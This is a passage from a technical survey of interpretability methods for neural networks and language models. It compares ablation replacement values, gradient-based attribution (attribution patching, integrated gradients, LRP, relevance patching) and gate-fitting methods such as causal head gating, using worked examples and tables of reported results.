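Li and Janson separate two ways in which a replacement can raise the error. Deletion removes information that the network needed, while spoofing inserts false information, so that the network treats the input as a different one or enters a state that it never reached in training. Suppose a network must distinguish two equally common inputs and relies entirely on one part to do so. If it loses the part's information, it should give each answer a probability of 50%, for an error of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), which reflects what the part contributed. If it instead receives the part's output for the other input, it gives the wrong answer a probability of 100%, and the error is infinite because of the false information.

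Even if each unit is given a value it normally takes, the combination may be one that does not normally occur. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. If the normal states of two units fill a circle of radius r, combining the largest value of each gives a point 1.41r from the centre, outside the circle. This is harmless if the change does not affect later layers, but it can also activate parts of the network that are normally inactive.

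In another of their examples, a hidden unit computes x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ and passes on only positive results. The class A inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the class B inputs are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The sum is never positive for these inputs, so the unit never fires. An experimenter adds the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first B input. This gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), whose sum is 0.5, so the unit fires. It is the only active hidden unit, and it changes the network's answer to A. The new answer therefore depends on a unit that no real input activates, even though the experiment appears to confirm how the network recognises class A.

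It is less clear how often this happens in language models. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such routes in four models so they knew which interventions relied on them. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", the distance from the altered state to the nearest natural one was worse than chance at identifying those interventions. Holding later neurons within their normal ranges and measuring how much of the answer remained worked better. By this test, at most 0.8% of successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models depended on abnormal activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of subject-verb agreement intervention that searched for an effective change while avoiding the directions that normally carry the information. These figures may be too low because the test often misses unusual combinations of individually normal values.

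Optimal ablation also involves a search, and Li and Janson acknowledge that it may activate mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, since spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. Liu and Chen did not test optimal ablation, but in their altered models, searches trained with the planted routes present often found and used them. A low ρ under optimal ablation is therefore good evidence that the model can do the task without a part, but weaker evidence that it normally does so.

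### How much the choice changes the results

In 2024 Li and Janson compared the methods on all 156 attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, using the task with two names. For the median part, the optimal constant did 11% as much damage as zero, 18% as much as a resampled value and 33% as much as the average. They attribute the other methods' extra damage to spoofing. The methods also ranked the parts differently. Li and Janson compared each ranking with the one from matched ablation, which they consider the best of the earlier methods where suitable pairs exist. The rank correlation was 0.91 for the optimal constant, 0.83 for both the average and resampling, and 0.59 for zero.

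Li and Subramani found much closer agreement when they removed whole sets of parts. Across pairs of tasks, the falls in accuracy under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97 for heads and MLP layers, and 0.86 or 0.80 for neurons, depending on how they selected them. The two results are compatible because accuracy changes only when the top answer changes, and removing a large set of important parts tends to change it whatever the replacement. The choice of replacement matters more for ranking single parts by small differences.

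Gao and colleagues use the average over the training text and defend this choice in an appendix. They found it much harder to satisfy causal scrubbing, a stricter standard under which an irrelevant part must be able to take any value it had in training without harm. They argue that the values of parts outside a circuit make no difference if the circuit does not depend on them, and that an unnatural value will usually hurt if it does. The average should then seldom make a circuit look better than it is. This reasoning applies when testing whether a circuit is sufficient by itself. But when scoring a single part, the extra damage from an unnatural value makes the part look more important than it is.

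*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) avoids relying on a single replacement value. It counts a part as unimportant for an input only if the output stays the same however much the part is ablated. This strict test still requires a decision about what full ablation means.

The table below matches common questions to choices. If a conclusion depends on small differences between parts, it is worth repeating the measurement with a second replacement value.

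| Question | Output | Inputs | Replacement value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can I delete this unit without retraining? | Error against correct answers | Everything the network must handle | Zero, or the average if I can adjust the biases |
| Does the network use this unit's variation? | Error against the network's own answers | A broad sample | Average, checked with resampling |
| Which parts decide between two answers? | Difference between their scores | Matched pairs | The partner's value |
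| How well could the network do without this part? | Error against the network's own answers | The task in question | Optimal constant |
| Does this part serve one task in particular? | Accuracy or error on each task | Several unrelated tasks | The same method for every task |

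## Estimating relevance in deep networks from gradients

Language models have too many parts to test by removing them one at a time. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron outputs in Chinchilla 70B for a single text of 1,024 tokens, and testing each one exactly would take a separate run of the model. Researchers therefore estimate relevance from gradients, as Mozer and Smolensky did. The main fast methods all multiply a part's output, or a change in its output, by some version of a gradient. They differ in where they take the gradient and how they treat nonlinear steps.

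### One formula behind several methods

For a single example, Mozer and Smolensky's ρ̂ is minus the unit's output times the gradient of the error with respect to that output. An attention head outputs a list of numbers, so the product becomes a sum over the list. If a is the part's output and g is the gradient of the error, then

ρ̂ = −a · g = −(a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + …)

Attribution patching extends this to any replacement value. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed it as a fast substitute for activation patching. It assumes that the chosen result L changes in a straight line as the part's output moves from a to the replacement r:

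estimated effect = (r − a) · g

Here g is the gradient of L at a. If L is the error and r is zero, the formula gives −a · g, which is ρ̂. Suppose a head outputs (2, −1) and the gradient of the error is (−0.3, 0.1). Replacing the output with zeros should raise the error by 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. If the head outputs (1, −1) on a partner input, patching in that output should raise the error by 0.3.

Two forward passes, one for each input, and one backward pass are enough to estimate the relevance of every part at once. For the largest GPT-2 model and a text of 100 tokens, Nanda estimates that this reduces computation by a factor of about 30,000 compared with patching each head at each position. Nanda admits that the comparison is a little unfair, because an experimenter could patch whole layers first and split up only those that matter.

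The straight-line assumption also means that the estimate for a layer of heads is the sum of the estimates for its heads. Adding estimates for heads in different layers would count some effects twice, because part of the effect of a head in layer 7 passes through the heads in layer 8. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy apply the formula to the connections between parts and delete the connections with the smallest estimates. This recovered circuits better than the earlier automatic methods, which actually patched each connection.

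### Head importance and the lost sign

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put a gate ξ on each attention head and scored the head by the average size of the error's derivative with respect to the gate:

I_h = average over examples of |∂E/∂ξ_h| = average over examples of |a_h · g_h|

The second form follows from the chain rule and is ρ̂ with an absolute value taken before averaging. Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial because large positive and negative contributions from different examples would otherwise cancel. In a fully trained network, they would cancel almost completely. Mozer and Smolensky avoided this problem by using a different error. Taking the absolute value avoids it with the original error, because the derivative on a single example is usually not zero.

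The price is the sign. Take three heads and two examples:

| Head | ρ̂ on example 1 | ρ̂ on example 2 | Average ρ̂ | Importance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always helps | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always harms | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Helps once, harms once | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The importance score is the same for all three, although the network would do better without the second head. Michel and colleagues found heads like the second one when they removed each of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder of an English–French translation model, one at a time. Only eight removals changed the quality of the translations significantly, and four of those improved it, by up to 0.24 points on a score of 36.05. A high importance score therefore means that the error is sensitive to a head, but a signed average or an actual removal is needed to tell whether the head raises or lowers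 the error.

The score still worked well for deciding which heads to prune. Michel and colleagues could remove about 20% of the heads from the translation model, and 40% from the language model BERT, without noticeable harm. Ordering the heads by the exact effect of removing each one alone gave worse results, so an exact score for single removals evidently does not guarantee a good order for removing many heads together.

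Choi, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Meets Importance*, criticise the score for ignoring where a head attends. When they pruned BERT by importance, accuracy fell sharply beyond a certain point, and some of the heads removed at that point had attended strongly to the words that made a sentence positive or negative. Adding a measure of how concentrated each head's attention is improved results by up to 15.2%. However, strong attention to a word does not prove that the model uses it, and they tuned the mix of the two measures separately for each task and pruning level, which may account for some of the gain. The sharp fall may also come from a term that the importance score leaves out. They prove that removing several heads raises the error by at most the sum of the heads' importance scores plus a term that grows with the square of the heads' outputs.

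The scores also go out of date, since removing one head changes the gradients of the others. *Greedy-Gnorm* (Guo and Sheridan, 2026) recomputes its scores after every removal. With about 20% of BERT's heads left, accuracy was 90.08%, down from 96.82%. Its score multiplies the sizes of the gradients for three of the head's weight matrices and does not involve the head's output, so it is less closely related to ρ̂.

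### Where the straight line misleads

The formula is exact only if L changes linearly between a and r. The most familiar exception is saturation, which in transformers often occurs in the attention weights. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and the first token's score is 8 higher than the second's. The softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to 1, gives the first token 99.97% of the attention. If the patch lowers the score difference to −2, that share drops to 12%, a change of 0.88. But the slope at the starting point is only 0.000335, so the gradient predicts a change of 0.003. Tokens with almost no attention pose the same problem. As *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes, a small share α becomes large only once its score has risen by about log(1/α), which is 6.9 for a share of 0.001.

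Kramár and colleagues found many important parts that attribution patching had ranked low for this reason. Most were queries and keys, the two vectors whose match determines an attention score. To correct this, the researchers compute the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only from there onwards. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

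Kramár and colleagues also describe a failure caused by cancellation. Suppose a part raises L by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, so that its true effect is 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value. To address this, they repeat the backward sweep once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. When the cancelling layer is blocked, the estimate reflects the part's direct effect. They then average the absolute values of the estimates, so the result again has no sign.

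Large changes also cause errors. In GPT-2 small, Nanda found that attribution patching approximated activation patching well for the outputs of heads and most layers but badly for the residual stream and the first MLP layer. Layer normalisation makes the size of a change matter relative to the whole stream, so replacing the entire stream is never a small change. The first MLP layer seems to extend the model's token dictionary, which has about 50,000 separate entries, and there is little reason to expect the model to behave smoothly between them.

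Gradients can sometimes identify a component that the exact test, activation patching, misses. GPT-2 small contains backup heads, which take over when another head stops working, so patching the head they replace shows little effect. According to Nanda, this compensation is strongly nonlinear and cancels the head's effect only over the full change in activation, so a linear estimate will probably be large. The estimate mispredicts the patch's effect, but it identifies a head that the model normally uses.

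### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates saturation with the function F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so a score based on that gradient assigns x zero relevance, even though x alone produced the output.

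Their method, integrated gradients, uses the average gradient along a path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × average of ∂F/∂x_i along the path

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. The scores of all inputs always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, they sample the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the path.

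The formula resembles Mozer and Smolensky's exact expression for ρ, the area under the curve of −∂E/∂α between a closed and an open gate. The difference lies in the other gates. With a baseline of zero,

- ρ_i adds up −∂E/∂α_i while gate i moves from 0 to 1 and all other gates stay at 1;
- integrated gradients add up −∂E/∂α_i while all gates move from 0 to 1 together.

Two small functions illustrate the consequences. In both, each input's score measures how much it adds to the output, so a positive score means the input raises the output.

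| Function and input | Removing x₁ alone | Removing x₂ alone | IG for x₁ | IG for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The output is 1 in both cases. Removing either input to the minimum reduces the output to 0, so the two effects add up to 2. Integrated gradients attribute the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is smaller all along the straight path. In the second function, either input alone is enough to produce the output, so removing just one has no effect, whereas integrated gradients attribute half the output to each. ρ is needed to find the effect of a single deletion, but integrated gradients are better at showing that two redundant units matter jointly.

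The division of credit depends on the path. For the minimum, the Shapley value, which averages over all orders of adding the inputs, would give each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective", but they prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to inputs with identical roles and values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that every such proof fixes the path and the class of methods in advance. The baseline is also a choice, and it matters for the same reasons as the replacement value in ablation.

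Language model researchers also use the name for a different calculation, which changes only one part of the model and lets the rest run normally. It estimates the same area as Mozer and Smolensky's method, but from measurements at several points. The result approaches the exact effect of patching as the number of points grows, but each part needs its own series of backward passes. Zhang and Wang (2026) estimate in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that using ten points per head would take about 25 days on one GPU for a single task in a model with 8 billion parameters.

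Zhang and Wang instead correct the estimate with a second derivative. Writing δ for the change r − a, the true effect is

effect = δ · g + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H holds the second derivatives of L with respect to the part's output. The same kind of term repaired ρ̂ in the example with squared error. It costs one additional backward sweep for each part that needs correction. For larger changes, they divide δ into several steps and correct each one.

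The second derivative has to cover the whole network downstream of the part. Zhang and Wang found that its correlation with the curvature of a neuron's own activation function was only 0.04. A correction based on the neuron's own curvature left an error of more than 750%, worse than no correction. The table gives the average error for the five most influential parts, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The name task is the one with Mary and John.

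| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Ten-point path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too slow |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |

A single correction can overshoot, as it did in Pythia-410M, where the patches changed the internal state too much for one second derivative to be accurate. On factual recall, the errors stayed large in every model tested, even with the ten-point path. More points should eventually remove the error, so the curve between a and r must bend too sharply to approximate with ten.

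A simpler change is to take the gradient halfway between a and r instead of at a. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that this comes close to the true effect. On mirrored sets of inputs, the usual gradient's error was about twice as large as the midpoint gradient's and had the opposite sign.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score at the output and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each of those shares among the layer below that, until it reaches the part or input of interest. Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to show which pixels an image classifier relied on. If unit j has a share R_j, unit i in the layer below receives

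R_i = Σ_j ( a_i w_ji / Σ_k a_k w_jk ) × R_j

The fraction is unit i's contribution to the input of unit j, divided by the sum of the contributions from all units that feed j. The fractions for each j add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation.

For y = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) at x = (3, 1), the contributions are 6 and −1, and the output is 5. The formula gives x₁ a share of 6/5 × 5 = 6 and x₂ a share of −1/5 × 5 = −1, and the shares add up to 5. This basic version of the formula is called the 0-rule. On this network, it gives the same answer as multiplying each input by its gradient, since the gradient is (2, −1).

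When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the fractions become huge. The epsilon-rule adds a small number ε of the same sign to the denominator, which shrinks all the fractions and removes some of the noise. The gamma-rule replaces each weight w with w + γw⁺, where w⁺ is w if w is positive and zero otherwise. This emphasises the inputs that raise the output over those that lower it.

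| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing each input alone | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| 0-rule | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Epsilon-rule, ε = 0.5 | 5.45 | −0.91 | 4.55 |
| Gamma-rule, γ = 1 | 5.45 | −0.45 | 5 |

With the epsilon-rule, the relevances add up to 0.45 less than the output, so conservation holds only approximately. None of the rules gives the true effect of removing x₁. Without x₁, the sum inside the ReLU is −1, which the ReLU sets to 0, so the output falls by 5, not 6. LRP divides an output among the inputs, so anyone who wants to predict the effect of deleting an input needs to check whether its relevance matches that effect.

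Transformers contain operations that are not weighted sums, and these need rules of their own. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list the usual ones:

| Operation | Why the basic rule fails | Special rule |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Scaling the whole input leaves the output unchanged | Treat the divisor as a constant |
| Activation function of the form x × s(x) | The output is not proportional to x | Treat s(x) as a constant |
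| Attention | The input affects both the values and the attention weights | Treat the attention weights as constants |
| Product of two signals, x × g | Each factor would receive the whole product | Give each factor half |

For normalisation, input times gradient adds up to roughly zero, because making every input 1% larger doesn't change the output. Holding the divisor constant turns the operation into a simple scaling, so the relevances add up to the output again. For a product such as 3 × 2 = 6, input times gradient gives 6 to each factor, or 12 in all, while the half-rule gives 3 to each, which adds up to the correct total of 6.

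A method that treats a quantity as a constant ignores any effect a part has through that quantity. One GPT-2 neuron makes predictions less confident by inflating the residual stream, and it works almost entirely through the divisor in layer normalisation. LRP that treats this divisor as a constant should therefore give the neuron almost no relevance. Treating attention weights as constants may lose little of the total effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that freezing them preserved 90% of the effect of patching a whole internal state. But that figure is an average over the whole effect, and a part that mainly redirects attention could still lose most of its score.

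Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different answers for two networks that compute the same function. This happens with the gamma-rule if another network computes 2x₁ − x₂ as 3x₁ − x₁ − x₂, using two hidden units that each copy x₁ and one that copies x₂. With γ = 1, the shares at (3, 1) are 5.36 and −0.36 instead of 5.45 and −0.45, although both networks give the same output for every positive input. This is a defect if the aim is to explain the function. It matters less to someone studying the hidden units, who wants to understand how the network computes its answer.

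*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to measure the importance of attention heads in translation models and found that a few heads in each layer received far more relevance than the others. Many of these heads had a recognisable role, such as attending to the neighbouring word, to a verb's subject or to the rarest word in the sentence. When the researchers later added gates to the heads to test how many could be removed, the heads with clear positional and grammatical roles were the last to be removed.

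### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues combined LRP with attribution patching. LRP can write a part's share as its output times a propagation coefficient, which collects everything that the rules do between the part and the model's result. Relevance patching (RelP) puts this coefficient where attribution patching has the gradient:

attribution patching: average over pairs of (r − a) · gradient
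RelP: average over pairs of (r − a) · propagation coefficient

The computation still takes two forward runs and one backward sweep. The code changes mainly by treating certain quantities as constants during the backward sweep. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the 0-rule for weighted sums, held normalisation divisors and activation factors constant, and applied the half-rule in the models that multiply signals. They used no special rule for attention. Because the 0-rule amounts to the ordinary gradient, the gain in the GPT-2 and Pythia models must come from the treatment of normalisation and activation functions.

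They tested the method on the task with two names, using 100 matched pairs of sentences from three templates and the logit difference as the result L. They patched the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs of eight models, then correlated the exact effects with each set of estimates. Each cell of the table gives the correlation for attribution patching, then for RelP, to two decimal places.

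| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
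| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |

Attribution patching had a correlation of only 0.006 for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 large, while RelP reached 0.956. Part of the improvement in GPT-2 small comes from the first MLP layer, where Nanda had already found the gradient unreliable. The gain for attention outputs was mostly small because attribution patching was already accurate, and RelP did slightly worse in GPT-2 small. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, RelP was better throughout, but its correlation never exceeded 0.622. We can't tell whether size is the reason from one task and one large model.

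Estimates can also correlate highly with the true effects and still be the wrong size. If every estimate were a tenth of the true effect, the correlation would be exactly 1. RelP's figures are therefore good evidence for its ranking of parts, but weaker evidence for its estimates of the size of each effect.

In a second experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with integrated gradients on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The parts were sparse features, which a separate small network extracts from the model's internal state so that only a few are active at a time. They estimated each feature's effect from 300 sentences, kept the features above a threshold and replaced the rest with their averages. On 100 further sentences they measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survived:

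faithfulness = (L with the kept parts − L with everything ablated) / (L of the full model − L with everything ablated)

RelP and integrated gradients produced circuits of similar faithfulness, although integrated gradients needed ten steps and RelP needed one backward pass. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance. In circuits of neurons instead of features, RelP did somewhat better than integrated gradients, but these circuits needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half of the performance. Zhang and Wang left RelP out of their comparison because it scores parts of the model at a different level of detail, so it remains open whether a propagation coefficient or a second derivative is the better correction.

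### Checking the estimates

How well gradients work depends on the model, so results from one model can't safely be applied to another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching in models that control robots from images and written instructions. In one of these models, π0.5, the correlation between the two methods was 0.089, which is indistinguishable from no relationship. For one type of change to the input, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect, but the real effect was negative.

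A basic check of gradient estimates uses two sets of exact measurements. Ablating or patching the parts with the largest estimates shows which of those estimates are too high. Doing the same to a random sample of the remaining parts can reveal important parts whose estimates are too low. If 5% of the remaining parts had large effects, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Rarer cases need larger samples, so Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the remaining parts together, which lets one run cover many parts. If no subset changes the result much, the remaining parts are unlikely to include one with a large effect, unless the effects within the subsets tend to cancel.

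Zhang and Wang propose a reliability score for choosing which estimates to examine. The score is the size of the second-derivative term divided by the size of the original estimate, so a score near 1 means that the correction is about as large as the estimate. In GPT-2, a head that detects repeated words ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Its reliability score was 1.32, far above the suggested limit of 0.3, and correcting the estimate moved the head up to 12th. In Pythia-410M, the limit of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong.

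Exact measurements of some parts of a network can also improve the estimates for unmeasured parts. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on any one text, the errors for many neurons have the same sign. They make 256 exact measurements per layer, some on a sample of neurons from across the whole ranking and the rest on the neurons with the largest estimates. They then add the sample's median error to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates.

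The sample has to be representative. Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates and used it to correct the others. This was worse than no correction in eight of nine settings, and it nearly doubled the error on the name task in Gemma-2-9B. They also used measurements on earlier texts to correct each head's average effect. This removed 75% to 79% of the error on factual recall in two models, but increased the error by 52% on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, probably because they had measured each head mainly on texts where its estimate was large.

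## Fitting gates to find what can be removed together

Most of the scores so far test one unit at a time, and they fail when two units carry the same signal and either one is enough. The earlier comparison with integrated gradients included such a case, which can also be written as y = min(1, u₁ + u₂). If both units output 1 and the target is 1, removing either unit alone leaves the error at 0, so each has a ρ of zero. Deleting every unit with a ρ of zero would remove both and raise the error to 1.

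A better estimate of ρ does not help. With two copies, the output stays at 1 whatever the value of one gate, as long as the other is open. The estimate is therefore zero whether it comes from the gradient, any number of sample points along that gate, or exact removal.

Removing units in pairs would reveal the two copies, but a model with 1,024 attention heads has 523,776 pairs, and a signal with three copies requires triples. Shapley values, which Dixit and colleagues used, give each copy 0.5 but take many runs. A cheaper remedy is to put a gate on every part, keep the weights fixed, and adjust all the gates together by gradient descent:

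minimise E(α₁, α₂, …) + c × (α₁ + α₂ + …)

The penalty c closes gates that the network does not need. For the two copies and any c between 0 and 1, the minimum lies wherever α₁ + α₂ = 1. The fit shows that the network needs one unit's worth of the signal, but not which unit should supply it. Gates of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) are equally good, and the starting values determine which one the fit reaches. Gao and colleagues fit masks of this kind to prune their weight-sparse transformers, and some methods for extracting programs from networks also train gates.

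### Causal head gating

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, put a gate G between 0 and 1 on every attention head of a language model. The gate multiplies the head's output just before the layer combines its heads. Gradient descent then adjusts the gates to minimise

loss = −Σ log P(correct text | prompt, G) − λ Σ σ⁻¹(G)

The first term is the prediction error on the task. In the second term, σ⁻¹, the inverse of the logistic function, maps gate values of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1 to 0, 2.2 and −2.2. A positive λ pushes gates towards 1, and a negative λ pushes them towards 0. Nam and colleagues clip this term so that the prediction error remains dominant.

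Without the second term, a gate near 1 would be ambiguous. The task may need the head, or the error may not depend on the head at all, in which case no gradient ever moves its gate. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates with λ = 0 first and continue from there twice, once with a positive λ (giving G⁺) and once with a negative λ (giving G⁻). Because both fits have the same starting point, a difference between them should come from the penalty. Three invented heads show how the two fits sort them:

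| Role of the head | G⁺ | G⁻ | Formula for the score | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | 0.95 | 0.90 | G⁻ | 0.90 |
| Interfering | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1 − G⁺ | 0.90 |
| Irrelevant | 0.98 | 0.03 | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) | 0.95 |

A facilitating head's gate stays open even when the penalty pushes it to close, and an interfering head's gate closes even when the penalty pushes it to open. An irrelevant head's gate opens or closes depending on the penalty. One passage in the paper swaps G⁺ and G⁻ in the formula for irrelevance, which would give the irrelevant head in the table a score of almost zero.

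Closing a gate completely is the same as zero ablation, so the method has the same problem with constant units. A head that adds the same vector on every input can count as facilitating even though it carries no information about the input.

Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using mathematics problems with worked solutions, questions about syntax, and common-sense questions. They repeated every fit with ten random seeds. To check the scores, they set the gates to G⁺ and switched the heads' gates between 1 and 0 in order of each score. Closing the gates of facilitating heads made the correct text less probable, and closing those of irrelevant heads barely changed its probability. Closing those of interfering heads made the correct text more probable until no such heads were left to close. This confirms the scores for a model with its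 gates at G⁺, which may differ from the intact model.

### Roles that change from one fit to the next

In the next table, a head has a role if its score is at least 0.5. The ranges in the last two columns cover the four models.

| Task | Irrelevant | Facilitating | Facilitating in at least one of ten fits | Facilitating in all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 63.0% | 25.6% | 68–73% | 0.7–1.5% |
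| Common sense | 64.6% | 27.4% | 57–75% | 3.0–18.7% |
| Mathematics | 39.0% | 52.6% | 74–81% | 18.3–38.3% |

Across all tasks, 84% of heads facilitated or interfered in at least one fit, but few did so in all ten. Syntax seems to need only a small set of heads, and many different sets are sufficient. Mathematics needs more heads, and more of them stay the same from fit to fit. Nam and colleagues attribute this to the task's greater complexity, as its solutions take several steps.

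The two copies explain part of the variation. If a fit ends with gates of (1, 0), the first copy looks facilitating and the second looks irrelevant. Another seed can reverse these roles. The penalty doesn't prevent this because σ⁻¹(α) + σ⁻¹(1 − α) is zero for every α, so all pairs of gates that add up to 1 have the same loss.

But some heads changed from helping to harming between fits, which spare copies would not do. On syntax in the smallest model, 72.1% of heads facilitated in at least one fit and 57.2% interfered in at least one. These figures add up to 129.3%, so at least 29% of heads did both. Nam and colleagues conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. For example, a head that counteracts another is useful only while the other is open. Some of the variation could also come from fits that stop at different, imperfect solutions. Either way, one fit is not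 enough to assign a role to a head.

Nam and colleagues also compared the gates with causal mediation analysis, which here means activation patching on matched prompts. They used the instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters and six word tasks, such as giving antonyms or the capitals of countries. For the patching, they shuffled the answers in each prompt's ten worked examples to hide the rule, then restored one head's output at a time from the run with the correct examples. They fitted the gates ten times per task and took each head's highest facilitation score, because a head that belongs to only one workable set looks irrelevant whenever the fit finds a different set.

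The heads that patching identified had significantly higher scores than the rest, as did heads that patching had linked to abstract patterns such as ABA and ABB. But a high maximum score across fits does not show that patching would also find the head, because between 68% and 74% of this model's heads were facilitating in at least one of ten fits on the three main tasks.

Gating has a practical advantage over patching because it needs no matched prompts. Nam and colleagues point out that competition mathematics problems seldom share a template, and that models solve them best by writing out several steps. The gates can be fitted to the whole written solution.

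A variant of the method separates working out what the task is from carrying it out. Nam and colleagues fitted gates that preserve performance when the prompt contains ten examples of a task but destroy it when the prompt contains an instruction and one example. They also fitted gates to do the reverse. Each time, they fitted the gates on five word tasks and tested them on the sixth. On forming plurals, the gates that preserved learning from examples left accuracy at 92% with examples, down from 98%, and at 0% with instructions. The opposite gates left accuracy at 0% with examples but at only 21% with instructions. Across the six held-out tasks, the gates meant to preserve learning from examples largely did so on four, and those meant to preserve following instructions largely did so on three. Learning from examples and following instructions therefore rely on partly separate heads, and the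 overlap varies with the task.

### Splitting the weights into pieces

A whole head may be the wrong thing to gate. If several heads share one computation, and each also takes part in others, no gate on a single head isolates any of them. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* therefore splits each weight matrix W into a sum of simple pieces, which it calls subcomponents:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …

Each piece consists of two vectors, U and V. Given a layer's input a, it computes the number V · a and adds U times that number to the layer's output. A piece thus resembles a hidden unit and can have its own gate. There may be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which matters for networks that compute more things than they have units.

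While training finds the pieces, it also fits a function that predicts, for each input, how far each piece can be removed. The prediction g, called the causal importance, lies between 0 and 1 and sets a lower limit for the gate m:

m = g + (1 − g) × r

Here r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the gate is always 1. If g is 0.8, the gate lies between 0.8 and 1, and if g is 0, it can take any value between 0 and 1. The network should give its original output whatever the values of r.

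The random numbers make it possible to detect pieces that cancel each other out. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Closing both gates leaves the output unchanged, so a fit that pushes gates towards 0 closes both, and causal head gating would classify two such heads as irrelevant. Closing only one gate changes the output by 5. Random gates include settings where one gate is more closed than the other, so training has to raise g to 1 for both pieces. The next table compares the methods on this pair and on the two copies.

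| Method | Two copies | Cancelling pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times output | 0 and 0 | 5 and −5 |
| Change in output when one part is removed | 0 and 0 | −5 and 5 |
| Fixed gates under pressure towards 0 | 1 and 0, or another pair that adds up to 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Causal importance g with random gates | 1 and 0, or another pair that adds up to 1 | 1 and 1 |

Gradients and single removals miss the copies, and fixed gates miss the cancelling pair. Causal importance detects both, but the way it divides importance between the two copies is arbitrary.

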